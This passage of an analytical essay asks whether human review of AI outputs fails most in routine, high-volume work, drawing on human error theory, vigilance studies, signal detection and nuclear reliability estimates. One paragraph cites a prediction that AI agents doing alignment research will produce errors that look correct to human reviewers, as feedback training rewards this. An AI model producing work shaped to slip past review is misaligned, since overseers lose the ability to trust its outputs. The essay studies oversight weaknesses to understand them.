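# Does human review of AI outputs fail most in routine, high-volume work?

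## The claim and how it can be tested

Many organisations that use AI systems have a person check their output before anyone acts on it, though the work of checking varies a great deal. People call this practice human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop", and the European Union's AI Act requires a form of it for systems it classes as high-risk.

One reviewer of AI outputs might work for a clinic, approving several hundred AI-drafted replies to patients a day. The drafts are a few lines long, cover the same few matters (repeat prescriptions, test results, appointments) and are nearly always right. That pace is realistic. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care doctors spend about an hour and a half a day on some 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. Another reviewer might be a biologist who has most of a day to decide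 whether a single AI-produced analysis of laboratory data is sound. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory where scientists review the outputs and logs of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. A result that looks complete sometimes turns out to rest on a shortcut or on misaligned data.

Human review of AI outputs may fail most in routine, high-volume work, such as checking drafts at a clinic, because nothing about the next draft gives the reviewer a reason to stop and think. The more obvious worry is difficult work, where a reviewer such as a biologist may fail to see what is wrong.

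### Terms

Human review means that a person checks an AI output or proposed action and can accept, correct or reject it before it takes effect. Oversight is a broader term, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use in *Keeping an Eye on AI* to include developers who watch for a slow decline in a system's accuracy and compliance officers who enforce contracts. Human review covers only the stage when an operator can still step in before harm occurs, which *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), treats as the most consequential.

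Routine work consists of many familiar, similar tasks that the AI usually does correctly. A hard case is a task where the reviewer must think the problem through from scratch to tell whether the output is right. Because this definition depends on how hard the output is to check, a task that is easy for the AI can still be a hard case for the reviewer.

The error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review. The miss rate is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. Prevalence, a term from research on visual search and medical screening, is how common errors are among the items a checker sees. For AI outputs, it equals the error rate.

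### The green button

The novelist Cory Doctorow (2023) made an early popular statement of the claim in *Supervised AI isn't*, a post on the site Pluralistic. He was responding to Microsoft, which had blamed human error rather than unsupervised AI for a travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. Doctorow argued that if a machine is right nearly all the time, its supervisor loses the ability to spot its rare mistakes, so a job that starts as "review every machine decision and press the green button if it's correct" turns into "just press the green button". The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the remark the same day.

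In his post, Doctorow claims that people are "neurologically incapable" of watching for rare events. His main illustration is airport screening, where staff find forgotten water bottles all day but miss the weapons that testers smuggle through. An analogy is not enough to support a claim this absolute. A reviewer who catches two errors in five is a poor safeguard but does more than approve everything. The post also doesn't separate rare errors, high volume and time pressure as causes of failure.

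In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the more measured argument that people who supervise AI agents and must approve one prompt after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop attending to what they approve. They also argue that routine decisions in general draw on fast, automatic thinking. Human error theory addresses whether the resulting errors are slips or mistakes.

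### Four properties inside "routine"

The clinic's drafts are numerous, familiar, easy to check and mostly low-stakes. These traits occur together so often that the word "routine" seems to cover them all, but each can occur without the others.

High-volume work can involve difficult material. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe experts whose colleagues use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. Each report takes hours to correct, and when too many arrive, the experts sometimes have to "let it go".

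Familiar material can also be hard to check. A lawyer who has read hundreds of AI-drafted briefs may still not notice that the latest one omits a controlling precedent. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that a document contains no sign of what it leaves out, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work.

Easy, repetitive checks can have high stakes. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University describes boring bank reviews where mistakes are rare, but the one error in 10,000 may be very expensive.

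Some mathematical models of review already distinguish these factors. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses separate quantities for the loss from keeping other work waiting, the risk that a given draft is wrong, and the loss if an error gets through review. In its model, a longer queue and rarer errors each shorten the time the reviewer gives each draft, even when the other factor is unchanged.

If reviewers in a clinic miss a larger share of errors than reviewers in a laboratory, the cause could be any of the four properties or the rarity of errors. To tell these apart, a researcher has to vary one and hold the others constant, for example by giving the same people similar drafts at the same pace and changing only the share of drafts that are wrong. Laboratory studies of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, use this design.

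### Four meanings of "fail most"

Review could fail most in routine work in the sense that it has the highest miss rate there, or lets through the most errors, or allows the greatest total harm, or falls furthest short of the protection that people assume it gives. The count of errors and the total harm come from a simple multiplication:

missed errors = outputs × error rate × miss rate

total harm = missed errors × harm per error

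The figures below are invented. They show how the answer can change with the meaning.

| | Routine outputs | Hard outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 100 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 20% |
| Wrong before review | 50 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 60% | 50% |
| Missed errors | 30 | 10 |
| Total harm, if a hard error does ten times the harm of a routine one | 30 | 100 |

Routine review has a higher miss rate than review of hard cases and misses more errors, but those errors do less total harm. The hard cases account for more of the harm if a hard error does more than three times as much harm as a routine error.

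#### The highest miss rate

This meaning is closest to Doctorow's because it concerns the reviewer's performance rather than the number of outputs. The claim would be supported if reviewers accepted a larger share of the errors in routine batches than in hard ones, when the errors are about equally visible in both. To measure that, a researcher must know in advance which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors.

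Equal miss rates in routine and hard cases would count against the claim, and higher rates in hard cases would count against it more. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a serious argument for expecting higher rates in hard cases. It discusses the use of AI agents for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It predicts systematic errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch, partly because the errors do not resemble human ones and partly because training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges. Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time could approve an analysis containing such errors. The paper also predicts that the quantity of work will rush reviewers, so volume would cause some of the missed errors even in alignment research.

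A miss rate means little without its counterpart, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Someone who rejects everything misses nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, therefore treats checking as signal detection, the standard mathematics for telling a signal from noise. Let H be the share of errors that the reviewer corrects (one minus the miss rate), FA the share of true statements that the reviewer changes, and Φ⁻¹ the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

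sensitivity: d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

criterion: c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and the criterion is reluctance to object. To extend the invented example, suppose the clinic reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of good drafts and the biologist wrongly rejects 20% of good analyses. The clinic reviewer then has a sensitivity of about 2.1 and a criterion of about 1.3, while the biologist has a sensitivity of about 0.8 and a criterion of about 0.4. The clinic reviewer is much better at recognizing errors but misses more of them because of a greater reluctance to object. A researcher who finds that reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare still has to establish whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed.

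A high miss rate is not always a failure. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost later to missed errors. In one worked case, the worker needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten to repair it, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, the best policy lets errors through in 0.85% of all drafts, whatever the error rate. The best miss rate is therefore 0.85% divided by the error rate, or about 4% when a fifth of drafts are wrong and 42% when one in fifty is. Below the threshold it is 100%, because the worker should not check at all.

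So a sensible worker who knew the error rate would, up to a point, miss a larger share of the AI's errors as it improved. Automation complacency is the narrower case of checking a machine less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, because it is usually right. To show complacency, a study needs an estimate of how much checking the stakes justified.

#### The most missed errors

A count of missed errors depends on volume, so routine review can miss more errors than hard review even without any lapse of attention. If both reviewers in the example missed exactly half of the errors, routine review would still leave 25 and hard review 10. The clinic reviewer would have to catch 80% of errors to leave only 10. Similarly, most babies with Down syndrome have younger mothers, although the risk rises with the mother's age, because younger mothers have most of the babies.

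Low error rates also produce many errors at high volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites AI-written clinical summaries with invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At those rates, 10,000 summaries would include about 147 with invented content and 345 with omissions before anyone reviewed them.

Audits that re-examine accepted outputs from both kinds of work would support the claim in this sense if they found more errors in total among the routine ones. The claim could be false if the AI were very reliable. In the example, if reviewers miss 60% of errors, the routine total drops below the hard total once fewer than one routine output in 600 is wrong before review. An organisation that looks only at finished quality may never compare these totals, because 99.7% of its routine outputs are right after review, against 90% of its hard ones.

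#### The greatest total harm

Testing this requires evidence of how severe the missed errors are. If reviewers catch dangerous errors but miss minor ones, such as a wrong opening time, the average harm of all errors will overstate the harm of the missed ones. Loss records would support the claim if they showed that many small errors in routine work added up to more harm than a few grave ones. However, a few disasters in difficult cases could cause more harm than all the small errors combined.

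Because harm per error is often a matter of judgement, it makes sense to report the break-even ratio and let readers supply their own estimate. Lijo takes a similar approach to AI tools that save time but let more errors through. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

Review also has a cost, and under the rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), it is worthwhile only if that cost is less than the loss per error multiplied by the drop in the probability of error. In the example, review lowers that probability from 0.5% to 0.3% for a routine output and from 20% to 10% for a hard one. Review is therefore worthwhile only if an error costs more than 500 times as much as the check for a routine output, or more than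 10 times as much for a hard one.

#### The widest gap between assumed and actual protection

This meaning also requires the share of errors that people believe reviewers catch. The EDPS warns that people who deploy automated systems, and people affected by them, may wrongly assume that operators will detect every anomaly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food-assistance payments in the United States, explicitly assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags, and also tries 60% and 100%. With review of AI-flagged cases alone, 17 jurisdictions reach the target at 60% and 21 at 100%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) recounts an experiment in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages. These rates are only loosely comparable with those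 in the simulation, because the doctors had no flags directing them to suspected errors.

In the invented example, the clinic reviewer catches 40% of errors and the biologist catches 50%. If their managers expect both to catch 80%, the shortfall is 40 percentage points at the clinic and 30 in the laboratory. But managers may well expect different rates from the two. If they expect 95% at the clinic because the checks look easy, and 60% in the laboratory because everyone knows the analysis is difficult, the shortfalls are 55 points and 10. If they regard the clinic's approvals as a formality, there is no shortfall there, however many errors get through. If they trust the biologist completely, the laboratory may have the larger shortfall.

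A test of this meaning therefore has to establish both how reviewers were expected to perform and how they did perform. Some evaluation methods make the expectation easy to find. For example, *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires anyone assessing an AI agent to specify a model of the human overseer and to report the result as conditional on that model.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists of features such as a stop button with studies of whether overseers detect wrong outputs over a set period. Only the studies measure what reviewers catch, and they are expensive. To test routine work, they would also have to run long enough, and include few enough errors, for reviewing to become as routine as it is at the clinic.

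## What human error theory predicts

In the early 1970s, the British psychologist James Reason was making tea when his cat howled for food, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. According to *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's memoir, Reason did not see the mistake as random, because both tasks were habits that involved spooning something into a container, the kitchen was familiar, and his mind was elsewhere. He later combined such observations with the work of the American psychologist Donald Norman and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Specialists in aviation and nuclear safety now teach the resulting theory of human error, which partly supports and partly contradicts the claim that human review fails most in routine, high-volume work.

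### Slips, lapses and mistakes

*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) sorts errors by whether the person's actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip when the person did the wrong thing and a lapse when the person forgot to do something. If the actions went as planned but the plan was wrong, the error is a mistake. A doctor who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, and a nurse who forgets to give a dose on time has had a lapse. A doctor who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake.

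Norman divided slips further, into types that *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) summarises. In a capture error, a habit takes over from the intended action. For example, a pilot used to flying with a flight engineer turns round to speak to one on an aircraft that has none. In a description error, the person has too general an idea of the target and acts on the wrong object, such as by turning the wrong knob. In a triggering error, the right action comes at the wrong moment or not at all. A reviewer who meant to stop at a doubtful draft but approved it out of habit along with the rest has made a capture error.

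Rasmussen distinguished three levels of mental control. At the skill-based level, people act from habit with little conscious thought. At the rule-based level, they recognise a problem and apply a solution they already have. At the knowledge-based level, they have no ready solution and must work one out. Reason placed slips and lapses at the skill-based level and mistakes at the other two.

### From careful reading to habit

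On the first morning, the clinic reviewer does not know what mistakes the AI tends to make. The work is knowledge-based, so for each draft the reviewer opens the patient's record, compares the drug and dose, and considers whether the reply answers the question. After a few weeks, the reviewer has a rule for each kind of draft, such as checking the drug and dose for a repeat prescription or the number for a test result. After some months of several hundred drafts a day, these rules have become habits, and the reviewer recognizes the form of a familiar reply and approves it.

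Practice mostly improves a reviewer's work. The practised reviewer is faster and knows where errors tend to occur. Reason points out that skilled work needs some inattention, since someone who concentrates on their feet while running downstairs is likely to fall. But perception also becomes less exact in familiar tasks, and people sometimes accept "a crude match to what is expected". Train drivers, for example, occasionally see a red signal as green where it has always been green for them before.

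A run of similar answers has a comparable effect. Reason describes a children's game in which the answers to successive questions are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke. The last question is what to call the white of an egg, and most people reply "yolk". A reviewer who has just approved forty correct doses, all in the same place on the screen, may be similarly primed to approve the next draft when it has 5 milligrams where the record has 0.5.

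Reason called errors of this sort "strong but wrong". The response is strong because it has succeeded so often, and wrong because this case differs from the earlier ones. Brian Toft, a British risk specialist who investigated medical accidents, called the form this error takes in checking "involuntary automaticity". People who repeat the same check many times start doing it without conscious attention, although they intend to check and believe they have. In Toft's account, the repetition causes the failure, so conscientious checkers can fail this way too.

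Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, describe something close to this at a British nuclear operator whose checking arrangements their firm reviewed. Checks had become habitual, with "little genuine appraisal" of the work. Two-person checks had become a superficial routine, and operators had come to take other safety-critical checks less seriously too. But staff also felt short of time, deferred to senior colleagues and relied on someone else to spot errors. Watson and Sides give no miss rates, so readers cannot separate the effect of habit from that of these other pressures.

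If a wrong dose gets past the clinic reviewer, the theory allows several explanations. The reviewer may have misread the number (a slip) or forgotten to open the record (a lapse). The reviewer may have relied on a rule such as "the AI gets repeat prescriptions right" in a case where it failed (a rule-based mistake). Or the reviewer may have knowingly approved the draft unread to clear the queue, a deliberate departure from procedure that Reason calls a violation. In Darby's summary, Reason notes that violations have immediate benefits and remote drawbacks. "Approval fatigue" could involve any of these four, and the clinic's log would show the same approval each time.

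### How often each kind of error occurs

SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an aviation safety encyclopedia, gives percentages that are often cited with this theory: 61% of errors are skill-based, 27% rule-based and 11% knowledge-based. The skill-based share is large at least partly because people do far more of this routine work than any other kind. SKYbrary adds that the order reverses when errors are counted per opportunity, which makes the error rate lowest in skill-based work.

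The table below applies SKYbrary's percentages to about 100 errors. The numbers of opportunities are invented.

| Level | Opportunities | Errors | Errors per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 10,000 | 61 | 0.6% |
| Rule-based | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% |
| Knowledge-based | 100 | 11 | 11% |

The reversal also occurs with less lopsided numbers, whenever people do more than about 2.3 times as many skill-based tasks as rule-based ones and more than about 2.5 times as many rule-based tasks as knowledge-based ones. The 61/27/11 split is therefore more like a count of missed errors than a miss rate. It fits the claim that routine work produces the most errors in total, but does not support the claim that any single routine item is the most likely to go wrong.

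SKYbrary cites no study for the percentages. They probably come from Reason's book *Human Error* (1990), which is on SKYbrary's reading list. The percentages alone don't show who made the errors, at what tasks, or how a researcher assigned each error to a level. They also describe errors that people make in their own work, so they are a poor guide to how reviewers' errors divide among the levels.

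### Noticing one's own errors

People catch their own slips more easily than their mistakes, which suggests that hard cases are the greater danger. SKYbrary reports that people detect on average 86% of their skill-based errors, 73% of their rule-based errors and 70% of their knowledge-based errors. They detect and correct about 70%, 50% and 25% of all errors of each type, respectively. If these rates apply to the errors in the table, about 18 skill-based, 14 rule-based and 8 knowledge-based errors remain uncorrected. Knowledge-based errors then make up a fifth of the uncorrected errors, compared with a ninth of the original errors.

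Pilots' incident reports support this. Alexander classified reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of flight incidents. Most described lapses or mistakes, and in most of those an air traffic controller had to step in. Few described slips, apparently because pilots corrected them before they led to a reportable incident. For the same reason, the reports can't show how many slips the pilots made.

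This objection is strong in the biologist's case. A scientist who misunderstands an analysis has no correct plan to compare it with, and Reason himself writes that errors "are certain to happen" when people face a new situation and are unsure what they are doing.

People usually notice a slip because the result differs from what they intended, as when they put cat food in a teapot. When a clinic reviewer approves a wrong draft, the draft disappears and the next one arrives, just as after a correct approval. The reviewer has omitted an objection, and Alexander notes that omissions usually produce no visible change to compare with the person's intention. A reviewer's slip may therefore be as hard to notice as a mistake.

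That inference stretches the theory, which psychologists developed mainly to explain errors by people carrying out tasks. Reason's examples are people who drive trains, make tea and prescribe drugs. A reviewer judges work that someone or something else has done, which could make errors more or less likely. In *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, Nakata argues that people can be very strict when checking others' work but are far less reliable when checking their own. Nakata also describes a "yes bias", in which checkers come to expect the answer yes because most items in industry are right and they give that answer repeatedly. Nakata supports these points with practical examples and earlier studies but does not measure the size of either effect.

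Reason lists several conditions that lead people to overlook a defect during inspection, including interruption, tiredness, hurry, not expecting a problem in that place, and having just found a different defect nearby. Several of these are common in high-volume work, but tiredness and interruption can also affect a biologist working on a long analysis.

### Numbers for checkers

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear plant use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that each person, including those who check others' work, will fail at each step. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the following figures for a person who checks someone else's work.

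| Kind of check | Probability of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Usual monitoring, with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Usual monitoring, without written materials | 0.20 |
| Special, one-of-a-kind check | 0.05 |
| Hands-on check that involves measurement | 0.01 |

The handbook gives routine checks a failure probability two or four times that of special ones. Swain and Guttmann's explanation is that a special request breaks the usual pattern of work and makes the checker more alert. A checker who believes an operator is reliable expects correct work, and may fail to "see" an error in plain view. Checkers may take more care when the operator is a novice.

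These numbers are weak evidence for the theory, because Swain and Guttmann partly derived them from it. They had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. They took the 0.10 from an earlier reactor safety study, halved it for special checks, reasoning that the checker would be more alert, and doubled it for usual checks without written materials. Their uncertainty ranges also overlap, at 0.05 to 0.5 for usual checks with written materials and 0.01 to 0.10 for special checks.

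The factory studies they drew on are more informative. Inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects, and tended to find fewer when no more than 1% of items were defective, when the inspection was passive, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect in each item. All three conditions apply to the clinic reviewer in the invented example, where 0.5% of drafts are wrong.

The table also does not compare routine checks with hard ones. Swain and Guttmann assume throughout that the checker can see the fault directly, without interpretation. Their special check is unusual but easy, like a supervisor watching a novice set a valve. The 0.05 figure does not apply to the biologist's check, which is also unusual but difficult.

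The handbook's routine figures should not be applied to AI outputs either. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages with planted errors had a miss rate of roughly 0.7, several times the handbook's 0.10 or 0.20. Judging whether a fluent message contains a clinical error is harder than checking the position of a switch.

Swain and Guttmann also estimate in the handbook that inspectors who tick off each item as they look at it overlook a wrong one with probability 0.01. For inspectors who look at several items and then tick them all, the estimate is 0.1. Swain and Guttmann guess that people use a checklist properly, ticking each item in turn, half the time, though some readers of the handbook's draft thought this too optimistic. On that guess, the average probability is 0.055, more than five times the figure for proper use. A reviewer who scrolls through ten AI drafts and then approves them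 together is working like the inspectors who tick several items at once.

The estimates for supervisors are much worse. Personnel fail to carry out a single, specific spoken instruction about once in a thousand times, so supervisors seldom check. When the task hasn't been done, Swain and Guttmann put the chance that the supervisor believes it has at 0.9. They use the same figure when maintenance workers forget to restore a valve, which happens one time in twenty. The estimates therefore do not show supervision improving as errors become more common, even though Swain and Guttmann explain the first estimate by supervisors' trust in reliable staff.

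They also describe an assembly plant where the rules required an inspector to look up the correct torque for a bolt, watch the assembler apply it and confirm the reading on the wrench's meter. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be and stood behind him. The assembler looked back at the inspector instead of at the meter, and eventually the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that this check caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of failure tenfold. The inspector was present and signed off every time, so a record of completed inspections would not have revealed the problem.

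### Adding a second checker

An organisation that distrusts one reviewer may add another. The usual argument for doing so resembles Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it and harm occurs only when the holes line up. Two checkers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred, provided that the second checker's failures are unrelated to the first's.

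SPAR-H, a method of human reliability analysis that the NRC uses, has formulas for cases where the failures are connected. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, an NRC training course, set them out. Let P be the probability that the second checker would miss an error if the two checks were independent. Once the first checker has missed it, the probability that the second does too is

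low dependence: (1 + 19P) / 20

moderate dependence: (1 + 6P) / 7

high dependence: (1 + P) / 2

The results for P = 0.1 are below. The last column assumes that the first checker also misses one error in ten.

| Dependence between checks | Second checker's failure probability | Errors that pass both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 |
| Low | 0.145 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | 0.229 | 23 |
| High | 0.55 | 55 |
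| Complete | 1 | 100 |

In the formulas, a second checker at high dependence repeats the first checker's failure half the time and otherwise works independently. The repetition happens one time in seven at moderate dependence and one time in twenty at low dependence. At high dependence, even a second checker who never failed alone would therefore miss half of what the first checker missed. Improving the second checker's skill then helps little. Reducing P, their probability of failing alone, from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers their probability of repeating the first checker's miss only from 0.55 to 0.505.

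An analyst chooses the level of dependence by asking whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time and place, and whether the second comes with new cues. Dependence is moderate if a different crew acts soon after the first, and low if it acts later. By analogy, two clinic reviewers who read the same draft within minutes of each other would have moderate dependence. The method also sets a minimum of moderate dependence for a third error in a series and high dependence for a fourth. Swain and Guttmann are stricter, assigning high dependence to the second checker of a routine task and no benefit to any further checkers, who may regard the assignment as "make-work".

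Analysts chose these levels as points on a continuum, so the table shows only the direction and rough size of the effect. Swain and Guttmann report an experiment that allows a comparison, in which inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of defects in a first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. If those are shares of all the defects, the first inspection missed 55% of them and the second missed 73% of those that remained. With P = 0.55, the formulas give a miss rate for the second inspection of 61% at moderate dependence and 78% at high dependence, so the observed 73% falls between the two. But the defects left after the first inspection were probably harder to see, and that alone could explain the lower detection rate. The inspectors also knew that they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge.

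Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, attribute dependence between failures to a shared or persistent mindset. A slip or lapse by someone who understood the situation does not make a later failure more likely, but a mistake may, because the wrong understanding can persist. A second reviewer should therefore be a good safeguard against a colleague's misreading, but a poor one if both believe that the AI always gets repeat prescriptions right.

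In their guidance, they see no compelling reason to assume dependence in a normal situation with good procedures. But they list a situation that triggers a well-practised response among the possible causes of dependence, along with missing feedback and heavy workload. New information can break the mindset, and so can an interruption or even a visit to the toilet, if it makes people look at the situation afresh. A change of crew does not guarantee this, because a whole organisation can share the same belief. The NRC's 2021 method likewise has analysts examine how a first failure alters the context for later actions.

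### Bainbridge on monitoring

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examines what people are left to do once a machine does the main work. Designers automate a process because they regard people as unreliable, but they then leave people to watch the machine and do the tasks that could not be automated.

Bainbridge argued that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. According to the NRC's SPAR-H guidance, performance typically falls after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. Operators who no longer do the work by hand also lose the skill they would need to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

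The point about attention supports the claim, although the clinic reviewer's job differs from watching a dial. The reviewer has to respond to each draft, which may keep them more alert than watching a silent display would, but responding may also just become a habit.

The argument also applies to hard cases. If designers gave a decision to a machine because it can weigh more information, more quickly, than a person can, then an operator cannot verify in real time that the decision is right and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. The biologist is in this position whenever an AI analysis involves more steps than one person could retrace in a day, however alert. Routine review also erodes the skills needed for hard cases. A clinic reviewer who has not written a reply from scratch for a year will be less prepared for the occasional draft that needs real thought.

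### Doubts about "human error"

Some safety researchers doubt that "human error" is a sound category. David Woods and colleagues, whom Alexander quotes, define it as performance that looks clearly substandard "when viewed in retrospect", so the label depends on hindsight. A doctor who answers messages quickly seems efficient, but the same pace seems careless once a reply harms a patient.

Sidney Dekker treats error as a symptom of deeper trouble in people's tools, tasks and surroundings. In Kelly and Boring's summary, an investigation should start from the error instead of ending with it, since workers have to reconcile safety with other goals. On this view, "the reviewer did not pay enough attention" is a poor explanation if the clinic allowed 36 seconds a message. Erik Hollnagel has argued that the everyday adjustments that make work succeed also sometimes cause it to fail. For example,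 a reviewer can miss a wrong dose by giving a draft the same quick glance that was enough to clear thousands of others correctly.

The criticism is persuasive about explanations of error, but it does not undermine the miss rate as a measure. A researcher who plants a wrong dose can record whether the reviewer accepts it without judging who is to blame. It is much harder to establish afterwards whether an acceptance was a slip, a lapse or a mistake, particularly from a log. Predictions about working conditions and counts of missed errors are therefore easier to test than predictions about the reviewer's state of mind.

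### Predictions

Except where hard cases are mentioned, these predictions assume errors that a reviewer could see without difficulty.

1. Reviewers will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, even if the drafts, the pace and the difficulty stay the same. A constant miss rate would count against Swain and Guttmann's view that expectation blinds the checker.
2. The miss rate will rise within a long session and over the first months in the job, although reviewers learn more about the AI's errors in that time. If experienced reviewers catch more of the same errors than new ones do, learning outweighs habit.
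3. Reviewers will miss errors that resemble the usual correct output more often than equally serious errors that look odd.
4. Reviewers will catch more errors when they regard a check as special than when the same outputs arrive in the ordinary queue. The handbook's figures suggest about half the miss rate.
5. Someone other than the reviewer will discover most of the errors missed in routine work, because approving a wrong output gives the reviewer no sign that anything is amiss.
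6. A second reviewer will miss a larger share of the errors that got past the first reviewer than of errors in general. For a reviewer who would miss one in ten alone, the formulas give between 14.5% and 55%, depending on how closely the two checks are connected.
7. When reviewers have ample time and are fully alert, they will miss a larger share of errors in hard cases than in routine work. This follows from the figures on self-detection and from Bainbridge's argument about decisions that people cannot verify. Routine work can then have the higher miss rate only if rarity, habit and haste more than make up the difference.
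8. Extra time and reminders to concentrate will reduce the miss rate more in routine work than in hard cases, where the reviewer may lack the knowledge to recognise the error at all. If they help equally in both, inattention is a larger part of the problem in hard cases than the theory suggests.

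## Laboratory experiments on attention and automation

Psychologists have used planted signals to study how people perform when they watch for long periods, look for rare targets, or work with machines that are usually right. The clinic reviewer's job involves all three.

### Long spells of watching

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more signals as their watch went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth sat cadets in front of a blank clock face with a pointer that jumped one step every second. About twelve times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the cadet had to press a key. These double jumps were about 0.7% of all movements, close to the 0.5% error rate in the invented clinic.

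The cadets missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. This decline in detecting rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement, and most of it came by the second half-hour. Researchers have since found it in tasks based on cyber-intrusion detection, partly automated train driving and industrial process control. Miss rates can also be high when events are rare during a long session. According to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), people watching simulated footage from several security cameras missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours.

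*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) attributes the decline in detection to mental effort rather than boredom. People rate these tasks as demanding and feel more stressed afterwards, and blood flow to the brain slows as detection declines. If watching uses up a limited mental resource, a reminder to concentrate will not restore it, which is a reason to doubt the claim in prediction 8 that reminders will help in routine work.

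#### Seeing less well, or demanding more evidence

When an observer detects fewer faults, signal detection theory can help show whether the observer has lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion. The theory assumes that each item gives the observer some evidence of a fault. Faulty items give more on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the observer sets a threshold and objects to any item whose evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and the criterion (c) is the threshold's position relative to their midpoint.

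False alarms help to distinguish a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. A stricter criterion reduces both correct detections and false alarms, while a loss of sensitivity reduces correct detections without reducing false alarms.

In most vigilance experiments, however, people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) therefore argue in their review, *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks*, that many reported losses of sensitivity may actually be changes of criterion. If a watcher's detections fall from 85% to 70% purely because the criterion has risen, a false-alarm rate that starts at 0.1% should fall to about 0.016%. Over 1,800 clock movements, that is a change from about two false alarms to fewer than one, which is too small to measure reliably. If the experimenter records no change in false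 alarms, the formula wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) tried to address this in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* by varying signal strength. They found evidence of a higher criterion for reporting a signal, lower sensitivity and more lapses, in which the watcher's response did not depend on the display.

These experiments support prediction 2 for a single session, but they do not follow anyone through the first months of a job. A cadet who looked away for a second could miss the double jump and had no chance to see it again, whereas in the clinic a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast with X-ray images, which remain in view until the expert moves on. Reviewers who set their own pace could in principle make up for a lapse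 in attention by looking again.

### Rare targets that stay in view

People miss rare targets even when they have unlimited time to look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for a tool among other everyday objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. This low-prevalence effect directly supports prediction 1, that reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

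Missing more rare targets can be sensible. Let p be the prevalence, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. To keep the total cost of wrong decisions as low as possible, an observer should object only when the evidence favours a fault by more than β to one, where

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a wrong objection / cost of a missed fault)

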